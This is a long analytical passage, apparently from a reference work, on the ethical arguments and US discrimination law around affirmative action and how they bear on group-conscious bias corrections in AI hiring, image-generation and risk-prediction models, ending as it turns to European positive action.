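In *Race Preference Is Morally Wrong* (2003), Carl Cohen writes that the University of Texas defended its preference for Black applicants as a remedy for deprivation in the state's public schools, but also gave it to Black applicants from private schools, and even from schools in France or India. The preference did not help white pupils from the same bad public schools, or the Black pupils whom those schools had damaged most, because they never got far enough to apply. Cohen accepts that injured people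 deserve redress, but thinks it should go to everyone who suffered the injury, in proportion to its severity.

An older version of the encyclopedia's entry describes how officials reviewing the policy for President Clinton kept returning to one hard case, whether a college should prefer the Black child of a Pittsburgh neurosurgeon to the white child of an Appalachian coal miner. Charles Lawrence and Mari Matsuda answered yes, on the ground that white privilege persists whatever a family earns. They may be right about race taken by itself. But preferring the neurosurgeon's child as compensation would require that this child has had the harder time overall, and the persistence of white privilege doesn't establish that. A better reply is that nobody can examine every applicant's life in detail, and that rough redress is better than none. The strength of the objection then depends on how rough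 the redress is.

Compensation requires a wrongdoer, a victim and a benefit that reaches the victim, and developers can rarely point to all three. The company behind an image generator did not keep women out of medicine, and the fictional women doctors it depicts cannot be compensated. Hiring fits the compensation argument better. If an employer's model wrongly rejected qualified women last year, the employer owes those women something. But the fitting remedy is to find them and reconsider their applications, which stored scores and résumés would make fairly easy. Favouring next year's female applicants would benefit different people, which is what Goldman and the others objected to.

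### Offsetting a bias that is still at work

An employer may also use a preference to cancel a bias that distorts its selection now, which avoids the question of what past generations owe. Mary Anne Warren argued in 1977 that men who lose jobs to a preference for women have probably gained from sexism elsewhere, and that the women who benefit have probably lost out because of it. The preference may therefore make selections fairer on the whole. James Rachels argued a year later that some white applicants have better credentials only because they faced fewer obstacles. He conceded that a preference might be unjust to some of them, but thought that having none would be unjust to Black applicants.

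Sher objected that a preference meant to cancel unfair advantages would have to fit each applicant's background, and that a blanket preference for women or Black people is far too crude. How much the crudeness matters depends on how widespread the bias is. Suppose a test unfairly lowers some women's scores by five points. If it affects 80 women out of 100, adding five points to every woman's score makes 80 scores right and 20 scores five points too high. The errors add up to 100 points, compared with 400 if the employer does nothing. But if the test affects only 30 of the women, adding the points creates 350 points of error, compared with 150 if the employer does nothing. An employer therefore has to check Warren's claim about what is probable.

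American courts relied on similar reasoning in the 1970s. According to the older encyclopedia entry, they ordered employers such as AT&T and the Alabama Highway Patrol to meet temporary numerical hiring requirements to stop discrimination that milder orders would have left in place, not to compensate anyone. Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks the arguments from anti-discrimination and equality of opportunity strongly support many affirmative action schemes.

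This justification carries over to AI models better than any other, because developers can often measure the bias. A developer can submit the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name, whereas nobody can interview the same candidate once as a man and once as a woman. If the woman's version scores five points lower, the developer knows the direction and size of the error for that résumé and can test whether a change to the model removes it.

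The paired-résumé test can't detect the problem that worried Rachels, because a model may treat identical résumés identically and still undervalue people whose résumés understate their ability. To show that it does, an employer would need evidence such as women hired with a score of 65 performing as well as men hired with a score of 70. The employer can compare performance only among people it hired, and its performance ratings may also be biased. A correction based on Rachels's argument therefore rests on weaker evidence than one based on paired résumés.

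The argument also applies in both directions. Where newer hiring models favour women or Black candidates over equally qualified men or white candidates, offsetting the bias removes that advantage. Someone who would correct a model only when it favours men needs a different argument.

### Is there a right to be judged on merit?

Many opponents object to racial preferences even when those preferences do some good. Cohen argues that equals deserve equal treatment, so it is always wrong to favour a group for a physical trait irrelevant to the benefit being given. Lisa Newton argued in 1973 that employers who favour women and Black applicants commit the same injustice as those who enforced segregation.

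The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered this objection in an essay for The New York Review of Books. The University of Washington's law school had rejected a white applicant named DeFunis. It would have admitted him with the same grades and test scores if he had been Black, Filipino, Chicano or American Indian. Dworkin denied that DeFunis had a right to be judged by intelligence alone. He argued that law schools select clever students because the community probably benefits from clever lawyers, not because clever people have a claim to a place. The school also gave preference to veterans who had been students there before going to war, and DeFunis did not complain about that.

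Dworkin distinguished a right to equal treatment from a right to treatment as an equal. The first is a right to the same share of something, as when each voter gets one vote. The second is a right to the same concern and respect, which may require different shares. For example, if a parent has one dose of medicine and two children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable, flipping a coin to decide who gets it does not show equal concern.

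DeFunis had only the right to treatment as an equal. The law school had to take his loss seriously, but a gain to the community could outweigh it, provided no less burdensome policy would achieve roughly as much. A school would fail this test if it funded scholarships by charging double fees to a few students chosen by lot, because it could spread the cost among everyone able to pay.

Dworkin saw that the argument might also justify excluding Black applicants. In 1945 the University of Texas law school rejected a Black applicant named Sweatt because of his race. An unprejudiced admissions committee might have reasoned that admitting him would leave the state worse off, because Texas firms would not hire Black lawyers and alumni would stop giving money. In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin held that nobody may be put at a disadvantage because others hold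 their group in contempt. The reasoning against Sweatt depends on such contempt, whereas the case for Washington's policy does not.

The encyclopedia entry defends Dworkin against Cohen by arguing that purposes determine which traits are relevant. Disability becomes relevant when a government decides that disabled people should not be shut out of work. In the same way, race becomes relevant to recruitment if a country decides to make its institutions less uniformly white. This reply shows that Cohen's principle does not settle the dispute, but it does not prove Dworkin right, because segregationists also had purposes that made race relevant. The dispute is about which purposes are acceptable, and Dworkin's rule against relying on contempt is one attempt to identify them.

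Goldman looked for a firmer principle and argued that rational people choosing rules for their society would want jobs to go to the most competent. But they would want this partly to give everyone an equal opportunity to succeed through effort, so he allowed temporary exceptions that made opportunities more equal. Even the critic who pressed the objection about who benefits and who bears the burden did not defend an absolute ban.

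Nagel (1973), in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, argued against the idea that the best-qualified candidate deserves the job. He held that justice does not require preferences, but that they are not seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is already unjust in tying large economic rewards to credentials. Simon replied that preferences make matters worse by cutting the link between people's rewards and their character, talents and choices. Nagel's argument weakens the case against preferences but gives no reason to adopt them. As *Procedural Justice and Affirmative Action* describes his view, the policy must also mitigate a greater social evil to be justified.

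Much of this applies to a model that screens applicants. If an applicant would come first under one sensible definition of a good employee and fifth under another, they can't claim to have deserved first place.

But Dworkin was writing about a single law school, and DeFunis could apply to other schools. If hundreds of employers rent the same screening model, a slight preference built into it will count against the same applicants every time they apply. Each of them loses much more in total, so a much larger gain is needed to outweigh the loss. The school could also name a benefit to the community, such as better legal services for Black clients. A company that sells software to private employers may find it harder to name a comparable benefit.

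### Integration, diversity and role models

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends racial integration as a central goal of affirmative action in *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny* (2002). She develops the argument in her 2010 book *The Imperative of Integration*. As the Jesuit Social Research Institute summarises it, segregation blocks Black Americans' access to economic opportunities, produces stigma and discrimination, and obstructs democracy. For instance, an elite drawn entirely from one part of society will not know what the rest needs. Anderson thinks investing in segregated neighbourhoods or enforcing discrimination law more strictly would not be enough.

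Her argument avoids the objection that the wrong people benefit. The neurosurgeon's child may have suffered little but can still help integrate a profession.

The argument, however, depends on results. Michael Merry, reviewing *The Imperative of Integration*, writes that few political ideals have had so much liberal support and produced such disappointing results. Workplaces and schools are more mixed than they were, but American society remains highly segregated. Preferences may also hurt the people they are meant to help. Richard Sander argued in 2004 that they placed Black law students among classmates with much better grades and test scores, and that close to half of the Black students ranked in the bottom tenth of their classes. He also argued that race-blind admissions would produce more Black lawyers. Other researchers dispute his methods, and several studies of undergraduates found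 that minority students did better at more selective colleges. According to the older encyclopedia entry, universities might be able to resolve much of the disagreement by releasing data on admissions and grades.

An employer with a segregated workforce could use Anderson's argument to defend a preference in its screening model, although it would need evidence that the people it hired would stay and do well. The developer of an image generator can't use the argument, because drawings of women doctors don't add women to a hospital's staff.

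Universities preferred to argue that racially mixed classes give everyone a better education, partly because the Supreme Court accepted that reason for decades. The encyclopedia entry finds four weaknesses in it:

- Its defenders slide between variety of ideas and variety of race.
- Universities would hardly abandon their preferences if studies found no educational benefit.
- If a mixed campus were essential to a good education, then graduates of Spelman College, where one student out of 2,097 was white in 2017, would be poorly educated.
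- Universities keep the shares of Black and Hispanic students fairly constant, but pay only variable attention to other kinds of variety.

One supporter of affirmative action quoted in the entry suggests that many others disregard this last mismatch, seeing no harm in it because they believe everyone understands that diversity is a stand-in for integration.

The diversity argument is stronger for image generators than for colleges. Someone who asks for a doctor and receives four pictures may find four different-looking people more useful than four similar ones. Google gave roughly this reason for varying the people in Gemini's pictures. But the practice may again fail to match the reason. If the purpose is to give users a choice, the pictures should also vary in age, build, clothing and setting. A developer who adjusts only race and sex probably has another purpose and should state it.

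Dworkin also suggested that successful Black law students might encourage others to apply. John Robertson of Syracuse University replied in a letter to the magazine that poverty and a history of oppression were the main reasons so few Black people were in the professions. He argued that quotas would do nothing about those causes, so quotas would have to continue as long as the causes did. He also thought it would be cruel to raise people's hopes with role models and then remove the quotas those hopes depended on.

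The lack of a stopping point matters less for pictures, because a developer can change a target at any time and nobody's career depends on it. But the role-model argument is also weaker for pictures, because an invented woman doctor, unlike a real one, doesn't prove that a woman can get through medical school. In the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, searching for pictures of jobs slightly changed people's guesses about the ages of men and women in those jobs. So pictures can probably shift beliefs a little, but the experiment did not test whether they lead any girl to apply to medical school.

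### Stigma and the reasons people give

Hill (1991) argues in *The Message of Affirmative Action* that what people communicate by an action depends largely on the reasons they give for it, so the same policy can have different consequences under different justifications. If a college tells Black students that it admitted them to reduce social tension, they may conclude that it would lose interest in them if the tension eased. If it tells them that it is paying off a debt, they may conclude that it will be glad to be rid of the obligation. Hill thinks that purely forward-looking and purely backward-looking defences both tend to send the wrong message. He prefers a justification that connects past and future, in which people who share a history of injustice try to build relations of mutual respect. He does not defend every programme, and calls it unconscionable for a college to fill a quota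 with students it expects to fail.

Stigma is a related objection. Carter begins *Reflections of an Affirmative Action Baby* (1991) by saying that he got into law school because he is Black. He had long suppressed this and insisted that he got where he was the same way as everybody else. But his story also supports the case for preferences, because he became a professor at Yale and is fairly sure that he would not have had the chance to try without the preference.

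Dworkin thought that feeling insulted does not make a policy unjust, since people who do badly on intelligence tests may feel insulted too. This is a good answer to the claim that a policy violates rights, but it does not make the stigma harmless. If colleagues doubt a surgeon's ability because they think she benefited from a preference, she suffers for it even if they are mistaken. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that the five main objections, including stigma, are either flawed or quite limited in what they imply, so they could still count against particular schemes.

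On Hill's view, correcting a model through hidden instructions is a particular problem because the developer gives users no reasons and leaves them to supply their own. People who received pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from Gemini had to guess what Google intended until it explained. Secrecy also makes stigma worse in hiring. If an employer's model is known to favour women but nobody knows by how much, colleagues can suspect that any woman it recommended owes her job to the preference. The employer could at least check whether the preference affected her score by running her résumé again under a man's name.

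### Three cases

Affirmative action in hiring and admissions always involves real people competing for places. A model's output may not involve any such people, and unlike an admissions decision, it may be a factual claim. The table compares three common tasks on both points.

| | Ranking job applicants | Drawing an unspecified doctor | Answering a question about group statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
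| Who may have caused the disparity? | The employer or developer, if the model scores identical résumés differently; otherwise schools, other employers and society | Photographers and caption writers, the developer, or the medical profession | Often nobody at the company, since the figure describes the world |
| Who bears the cost of a correction? | Applicants who drop down the ranking | Viewers, if the pictures mislead them | The user, if the answer is wrong |
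| Does anyone lose a place? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the output assert a fact? | Partly, because a score is a prediction | Hardly at all in one picture, more so across many | Yes |

Suppose an employer uses a model to score résumés and plans to interview the ten applicants with the highest scores, who are eight men and two women. It then resubmits all the women's résumés under men's names. Their scores rise, and the top ten would now be six men and four women. The employer chose the model, so it is responsible for the error. If it corrects the scores, two men lose interviews, but they had those interviews only because the model marked the women down. The corrected result is what equal treatment would have produced. It would be better for the employer to use a model that ignores names than to add points to every woman's score. US law also limits how the employer may correct the scores.

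Now suppose the employer wants to interview five men and five women. One more man loses his interview, even though his corrected score is in the top ten. The employer owes him the kind of reason that Dworkin required, including an explanation of why no gentler policy would do. Often a gentler policy would do. The employer could interview the ten people with the highest corrected scores and the next two women, for a total of six men and six women. None of those six men would lose an interview, though each would face more competition for the job.

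Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, but when users there ask an image generator for a doctor without specifying gender, it shows a woman 15% of the time. Raising the figure to 40% corrects an error, and hardly anyone could object. Raising it to 50% is harder to justify. The compensation and integration arguments for affirmative action don't support it, so the developer has to argue that it gives users variety or changes what viewers expect. These are modest reasons, but they may be enough because the change does little harm. No doctor loses a job, a single picture of a woman doctor is realistic, and a user who wanted a man can ask for one. The main harm is that people who see many such pictures may overestimate women's share of the profession.

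This depends on the request. If a user asks for a picture of the medical staff of a particular hospital in 1890, the picture represents real people, and neither variety nor a hopeful view of the future is a good reason to depict them inaccurately.

When a user asks what share of American chief executives are women, the correct answer is 31%. A model that said 50% would deceive the user, however good the developer's motives. None of the arguments for affirmative action supports giving a false figure. They are arguments for giving someone a place, which a college can do without misreporting anyone's grades. Anderson's argument even depends on accurate figures, because nobody can tell whether a profession is integrated without knowing who works in it.

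A developer may still correct a statistic that is wrong. Suppose that, in police records, 30 out of 100 people released from prison in group A committed another crime, and 20 out of 100 in group B. If good evidence showed that the police caught 75% of those who reoffended in group A but only 50% in group B, the true number would be 40 in each group. The model should then give the corrected figures with an explanation. Without reliable catch rates, this calculation is impossible, and a suspicion that the police are biased does not justify reporting that the groups are equal. The model's answer should then include the recorded figures, the fact that they count only people who were caught, and any evidence that this distorts the comparison.

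### Repairing an error and choosing an outcome

A developer who repairs a measured error relies on a standard that opponents of affirmative action share. Cohen wants institutions to judge people without regard to race, and a model that lowers a score because of a name fails that standard. The repair also has a stopping point, which is when the gap is gone.

Someone who pursues a preferred outcome has much more to defend. They need to justify the target, show that the correction will help reach it, explain why some people should lose out, and say when the correction will end. An employer with a segregated workforce might be able to do all this, but it would be relying on disputed evidence about the effects of preferential treatment.

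Some corrections fall in between. In Kim's loan example, a lender that adjusts for the effect of employers' discrimination on Black borrowers' incomes has a reason of justice for doing so, not only a preference about who should get loans. But the lender has to estimate how much of the difference in default rates comes from discrimination, and someone has to pay for any additional defaults.

The amount of harm a correction does matters, as well as the type of reason for it. Making an image model draw women as 50% of doctors instead of 40% is meant to achieve a particular outcome, but it needs less justification than taking an interview away from one man for the same purpose.

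A developer may be tempted to present a preferred outcome as the correction of an error. Dworkin saw this temptation in the DeFunis case. Justice William Douglas had suggested that a law school could give minority applicants' aptitude tests less weight because the tests measured their ability poorly. The school could then admit much the same students as the University of Washington had. If the tests do measure ability poorly, that is a good reason to discount them. But Dworkin called the method devious if a school used it to reach a result it had already chosen.

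One way to tell whether a developer is correcting bias or favouring a group is to ask whether they would also correct the opposite error. Cohen cites a lawsuit about the US housing department, which gave preference to Asian men in hiring because they made up 3.4% of its professional staff but 3.5% of the wider technical workforce. White men were 5% of its technical staff and 36% of that workforce, yet the department gave them no preference, so it was not following a general policy of correcting imbalances. Similarly, a developer who fixes hiring models that favour men but leaves alone those that favour women has adopted a preference for women, and should defend it as one.

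## What discrimination law asks of a group-conscious correction

An employer that adds points to women's scores to reach a target may have to defend the practice in court. Since the 1970s, American judges have broken the general demand for justification into narrower questions: what the measure is for, what evidence there is of the wrong it is meant to repair, how closely it fits that wrong, how it burdens other people, and when it will end.

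The two most relevant laws are the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, including public employers and state universities, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which binds most employers, public and private. In 2022, Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* found no case law on how far developers may use race to correct predictive models, so scholars argue by analogy from cases about medical students, firefighters and building contractors.

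### Classification and subordination

Lawyers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. On the anticlassification view, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by race or sex, whoever benefits. On the antisubordination view, it is wrong because it keeps a disadvantaged group down. A rule can do that without mentioning the group, and a rule that mentions the group may help undo it. Owen Fiss made the classic case for the second view in 1976, proposing that judges ask whether a practice worsens the position of a specially disadvantaged group. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) cites Reva Siegel's observation that many early defences of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, would sound like antisubordination arguments today.

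Suppose a hiring model isn't given applicants' sex but has learned to score women five points too low. Someone who opposes only classification by sex accepts the model but objects when the employer adds five points to every woman's score. Someone who opposes subordination objects to the model and may welcome the added points. If the model favours women instead, a rejected man gets little help from the antisubordination view, but the anticlassification view protects him once someone builds the preference in deliberately.

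The Supreme Court has moved towards anticlassification. Seattle's school district used race to break ties for places at popular schools, favoring students whose race would bring a school closer to balance. The Court struck down the policy in 2007, even though its purpose was integration. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) see a basic conflict between anticlassification and most methods for making models fair, which require information about who belongs to which group.

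### What governments have to prove

When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the classification serves a compelling interest, meaning a purpose of the highest importance, and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it fits that purpose closely and burdens other people no more than necessary. Courts apply a somewhat less demanding test to classifications by sex.

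In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a medical school had reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. Justice Lewis Powell, whose opinion guided later cases, refused to let the school use those places to make up for discrimination by society in general, which he called "an amorphous concept of injury". The school was young and couldn't identify any discrimination of its own. Powell accepted a different purpose, the educational benefits of a diverse class, as long as race was only one consideration among several.

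*City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989) concerned a rule requiring Richmond's main building contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The city pointed out that half its residents were Black but minority-owned firms had received less than 1% of its main contracts. The Court said the city should have compared that figure with minority-owned firms' share of the firms qualified to do the work. It also objected that the plan covered Aleuts, a people from Alaska, although nobody had shown that Richmond's building trade had discriminated against any. A developer repeats the city's mistake by comparing women's share of the engineers a model selects with their share of the population instead of their share of qualified engineers.

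Two cases about the University of Michigan followed in 2003. The Court struck down an undergraduate system that gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale, but upheld the law school's practice of considering race flexibly without a fixed weight. Ho and Xiang point out that this distinction fits computer programs poorly. Any preference in a program is ultimately a number, so a developer can't avoid the fixed weight that led the Court to strike down the undergraduate system. Taken to its extreme, requiring individual consideration might mean that a human has to make the decision.

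*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at nearly all American universities. The rule applies to Harvard, a private university, because it accepts federal money. The majority thought courts couldn't measure goals such as training future leaders. It reasoned that an advantage for some applicants disadvantages others because places are limited. It also found the racial categories crude, since "Asian" groups people of Indian and Chinese descent together, and it saw no clear end to the programmes. Universities may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, if they credit the applicant for personal qualities such as courage and not for race.

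Many group-conscious corrections would be vulnerable to the same objections. A developer who aims for "diversity" in a model's selections hasn't specified a measure that would show when to stop. The résumé-model edit that Karvonen and Marks tested relies on a direction between "Black" and "white", so it is unclear what the edit should do for people who are neither.

The Court left room for governments to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A city could try to meet that standard if it had used an unlawfully biased hiring model, but not if it merely wanted its workforce to resemble its population.

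### What employers have to prove

Title VII has been more permissive. The Supreme Court upheld Kaiser Aluminum's reserved training places for Black workers in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), and a county agency's affirmative action plan for women in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman when it promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 in an interview to her 73. The agency's short-term goal was to place three women in 55 expected openings.

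Bent draws three conditions from these cases. The employer must show a manifest imbalance in a job from which the group has traditionally been shut out. The plan must not "unnecessarily trammel" other people's interests, for example by getting them dismissed or barring them from promotion. A plan that reserves a set number of places must be temporary, and the employer may use it to reach a balance but not to maintain one.

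A later case made employers more cautious. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion. All ten candidates in line for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white, as were seven of the nine in line for captain; the other two were Hispanic. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court held that this was disparate treatment, however good the city's motive. The city could discard the results because of race only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and the Court found that it did not.

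That standard can make it hard for an employer to justify correcting a biased model. As a rule of thumb, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's. If 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women get interviews, the women's rate is 62.5% of the men's, which is below that threshold. But under *Ricci* the employer also has to consider whether it could win a lawsuit over the gap. Bent notes that a model designed to find good employees may count as job-related almost by definition. The employer would then have a good defence for the uncorrected model, and therefore no legal justification for a correction that uses sex or race.

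An employer is better placed to defend a correction if its own tests show that a woman's name alone lowers a résumé's score. Without the correction, it would struggle to convince a court that marking people down for their names is a business necessity.

Bent thinks the affirmative action cases offer a better defence than *Ricci*. A federal appeals court distinguished an employer that designs a fairer procedure in advance from one that overturns results because of who won. The first may have an affirmative action plan, while the second must satisfy *Ricci*. On this view, an employer should test its model on sample data and correct it before any applicant depends on the result. Bent would also let employers act on a predicted disparity even if their workforce shows no imbalance yet. This would extend the doctrine, though the EEOC guidelines he cites gave the extension some support.

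*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) removed an obstacle to challenging such a correction. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required her to show additional "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. *Ames* did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, but a man who loses an interview because of a correction now faces the same initial burden as a woman who loses one because of a biased model.

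The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 the president issued an executive order directing agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step changed Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, so employers still have a legal reason to look for biased results.

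### Race-adjusted test scores

In the late 1980s, the most widely used employment test in the United States was the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of twelve subtests of thinking, perception and manual skill. The Department of Labor believed the test could help select people for all 12,000 jobs in the American economy, and used it to decide which applicants to refer to employers.

Referrals by raw score would have heavily favoured white applicants, so the department converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial group. In an example Bent gives, the same raw score of 300 put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd.

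The adjustment had a serious defence. In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council found that the test predicted job performance only modestly, so ranking people by raw scores would turn away a larger share of capable Black applicants than of capable white applicants. This objection to unequal false negative rates came decades before the dispute over COMPAS. Opponents replied that the government was reporting different results for the same test performance because of race.

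President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990, saying that it would lead employers to hire by quota. The compromise that became law the next year included section 703(l) of Title VII. It forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even under a valid affirmative action plan. Courts have been more lenient about physical fitness. One appeals court allowed a test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women, on the ground that these were equally demanding.

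It is an open question whether the ban covers a model that ranks résumés. Bent argues that it does not, because Congress wrote "tests" here but used the broader "employment practice" elsewhere in the statute, and because the 1991 debates were about aptitude tests. In his example, an employer with a valid plan requires a grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants. The cutoffs differ, but grades are not an employment test. Kim is more cautious. A model that uses only past records might fall outside the ban, but Kim warns that adjusting its scores to equalise outcomes could still count as race-norming.

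The wording supports Bent's reading, at least for résumés. But a hiring program that has applicants solve puzzles or answer questions is much more like the old test battery. Even if résumé scores fall outside section 703(l), the employer still faces Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment and needs a plan that meets the *Weber* and *Johnson* conditions.

### Corrections that classify nobody

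Existing law supports Kim's objection to starting with affirmative action, as Bent does. The law often lets officials consider race as long as they don't decide individual cases by it. Governments collect racial data in the census and study racial gaps in health without triggering strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court also showed no concern about a Texas rule that guaranteed places at state universities to the top tenth of every high school class, even though the state knew that many schools were segregated and that the rule would therefore admit more Black and Hispanic students.

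A health care program studied by Obermeyer and colleagues chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients tended to receive less care than equally sick white patients, so they cost less, and the program underestimated their needs. When the researchers had it predict chronic illness instead, the racial gap shrank substantially and the predictions remained good. The researchers needed racial data to find the problem, but the corrected program doesn't treat any patient differently because of race.

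The table summarises how Kim's argument applies to five kinds of correction. It predates the 2023 decision.

| Correction | Use of group data | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Predict something more relevant, such as illness instead of cost | To find the problem | An ordinary design choice |
| Collect more data on a group with too little | To decide whose data to collect | Lawful, since it decides nobody's application |
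| Drop an unreliable input, such as prejudiced ratings | To find out which inputs are unfair | Lawful, especially if the developer can say what is wrong with the input |
| Remove inputs automatically until selection rates match | To steer training towards a number | Uncertain |
| Set separate cutoffs or fixed shares | To decide individual cases | Probably unlawful without a special justification |

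Kim and Bent also disagree about how a rejected applicant could prove that a correction made the difference. Bent thinks the proof would be simple in principle. The applicant's lawyers would obtain the program, switch off the correction and run it again. If the applicant then got the job, the correction was decisive.

Kim replies that there may be no single uncorrected model to go back to. Even with the same method and data, a different random sample can change who succeeds, and researchers have found that removing one person from the training data can reverse the result for someone else. On this view, a correction usually changes an applicant's odds, as advertising a job more widely does, and courts don't treat wider advertising as discrimination.

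Kim's reply is strongest for choices made early, such as what the model should predict. It is weaker when an employer adds a step to a finished model that reorders its ranking of applicants based on sex. The employer then has the original ranking too, and a man who dropped from ninth to eleventh can cite it as evidence that the step moved him down.

### Race in training and race at prediction

Some methods use race during training but not when the model makes predictions. Yang and Dobbie use an imaginary group of 50 Black and 50 white defendants to show why a developer might want this. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the white defendants have a criminal record, perhaps partly because of discriminatory policing. A program has to predict who will miss a court date.

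If the developer includes race in the calculation, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33. If the developer leaves race out, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points. The record is now partly standing in for race. In general, when the calculation leaves race out, the weight on a record becomes

β₂ + β₃ × α

Here β₂ is the weight on a record when race is included, β₃ is the weight on being Black, and α measures how closely having a record and being Black go together. Of the 55 people with a record, 40 are Black, or 73%. Of the 45 without one, ten are Black, or 22%. The difference, α, is about 0.505. Multiplying α by 33 gives nearly 17 points, which is the increase in the weight on a record.

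Yang and Dobbie propose two corrections. In the first, the developer includes race when calculating the weights, then enters the same average value for everyone's race when making predictions. In the second, the developer calculates the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone. In both, two people who differ only in race get the same prediction. The table shows the average predicted risk for each group.

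| Method | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Include race | 80% | 20% |
| Leave race out | 67% | 32% |
| Learn with race, predict with an average value | 64% | 37% |
| Learn from white defendants only | 53% | 20% |

These corrections make the predictions less accurate in a way that the averages don't show. In the example, 82% of people with a record miss their court date. The program predicts that rate when it leaves race out, but predicts 74% with the first correction. The second correction predicts about 37 missed dates among the 100 defendants, when there are really 50. A developer can defend the lower figures if the records exaggerate Black defendants' risk, but has to show that they do. Yang and Dobbie also tested both methods on data from New York City's pretrial system, and found that both would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained compared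 with commonly used programs.

Yang and Dobbie argue that neither method is the kind of racial classification that should trigger strict scrutiny. They reason that nobody's own race affects their prediction, and that the developer uses racial data much as a census does. This argument seems good for the first method. The second is harder to defend before judges who dislike racial classification, because the developer sorts people by race to decide whose records the program will learn from.

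Keeping race out of the prediction step also doesn't guarantee that a method is lawful. As Kim points out, a bigoted developer could use racial labels in training to find close substitutes for race, then build a model that excludes Black applicants without using their race as an input. This would be disparate treatment because the developer intended to discriminate.

Using race at prediction is legally riskier, even when it would make a model more accurate. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company whose model gives applicants credit for optional computer science courses. If minority students avoid those courses because they feel unwelcome, the number of courses is a poor measure of their ability. A model that has each applicant's group as an input can give the courses less weight for minority applicants and identify more of the strong applicants. Kim thinks this use of race should be lawful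 because the model then evaluates everyone on evidence relevant to them.

But the Supreme Court has struck down rules based on accurate generalisations about the sexes. Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men. Police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and 0.18% of young women, but in 1976 the Court found this too weak a reason for different age limits. Two years later, it ruled that an employer could not charge women more for their pensions, although women as a group lived longer. Hedden's coin example showed that accurate scores may have to depend on group membership, but American law often forbids acting on such scores when the groups are races or sexes.

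In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed separate versions of COMPAS for men and women because a single version would have overestimated women's risk. But the defendant hadn't raised an equal protection claim, and the court hinted that such a claim might have changed the result.

### Which arguments the 2023 decision weakened

Before 2023, a developer could compare a model that used race as one input among hundreds to Michigan's law school, which had considered race along with many other factors in admissions. Ho and Xiang were not convinced, because Michigan's undergraduate admissions system had also considered many factors and still lost in court. *Students for Fair Admissions* removed most of the comparison's remaining force and made it much harder to defend a correction by appealing to the value of diversity.

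Ho and Xiang had recommended a different set of cases, in which courts had accepted numerical preferences in government contracting if the government could show a strong basis in evidence that it had contributed to the disparity. Officials would compare minority-owned firms' share of contracts with their share of the qualified firms, and use statistics to rule out innocent explanations. A developer can also use this approach to decide how large a correction should be. If a university proved that its preference for the children of graduates had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have a reason to add 20 points rather than 10 or 40.

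The remedial argument is still available in principle, since the 2023 decision allows remedies for identified discrimination. But Ho and Xiang warned that the doctrine was unstable, and the contracting programmes have since been weakened. In July 2023 a federal court in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged. In October 2025 the Department of Transportation dropped similar presumptions based on race and sex from its own contracting programme.

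The approach also protects fewer people than it might seem to. If a city agency trains its hiring model on a technology company's records, the model may repeat the company's bias. But the agency did not cause that bias and may have no right to use race to remedy it. New developers are in the same position as the young medical school in *Bakke*.

Kim's argument has lasted better because the 2023 decision was about giving individuals an advantage because of their race, not about removing a bad input or choosing a better target. But the Court warned universities not to do indirectly what it had forbidden them to do directly, and opponents have tried to extend that warning to neutral rules. In 2023, an appeals court rejected their challenge to a selective public high school in Virginia that had begun reserving places for the best pupils from every middle school. The Supreme Court declined to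 hear the case the following year. That refusal set no precedent, so a developer who adopts a neutral rule solely to change the racial balance still takes some risk.

### Positive action in Europe

European law calls such measures "positive action". The EU's founding treaties expressly let member states give "specific advantages" to the under-represented sex at work, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited how they may do so.

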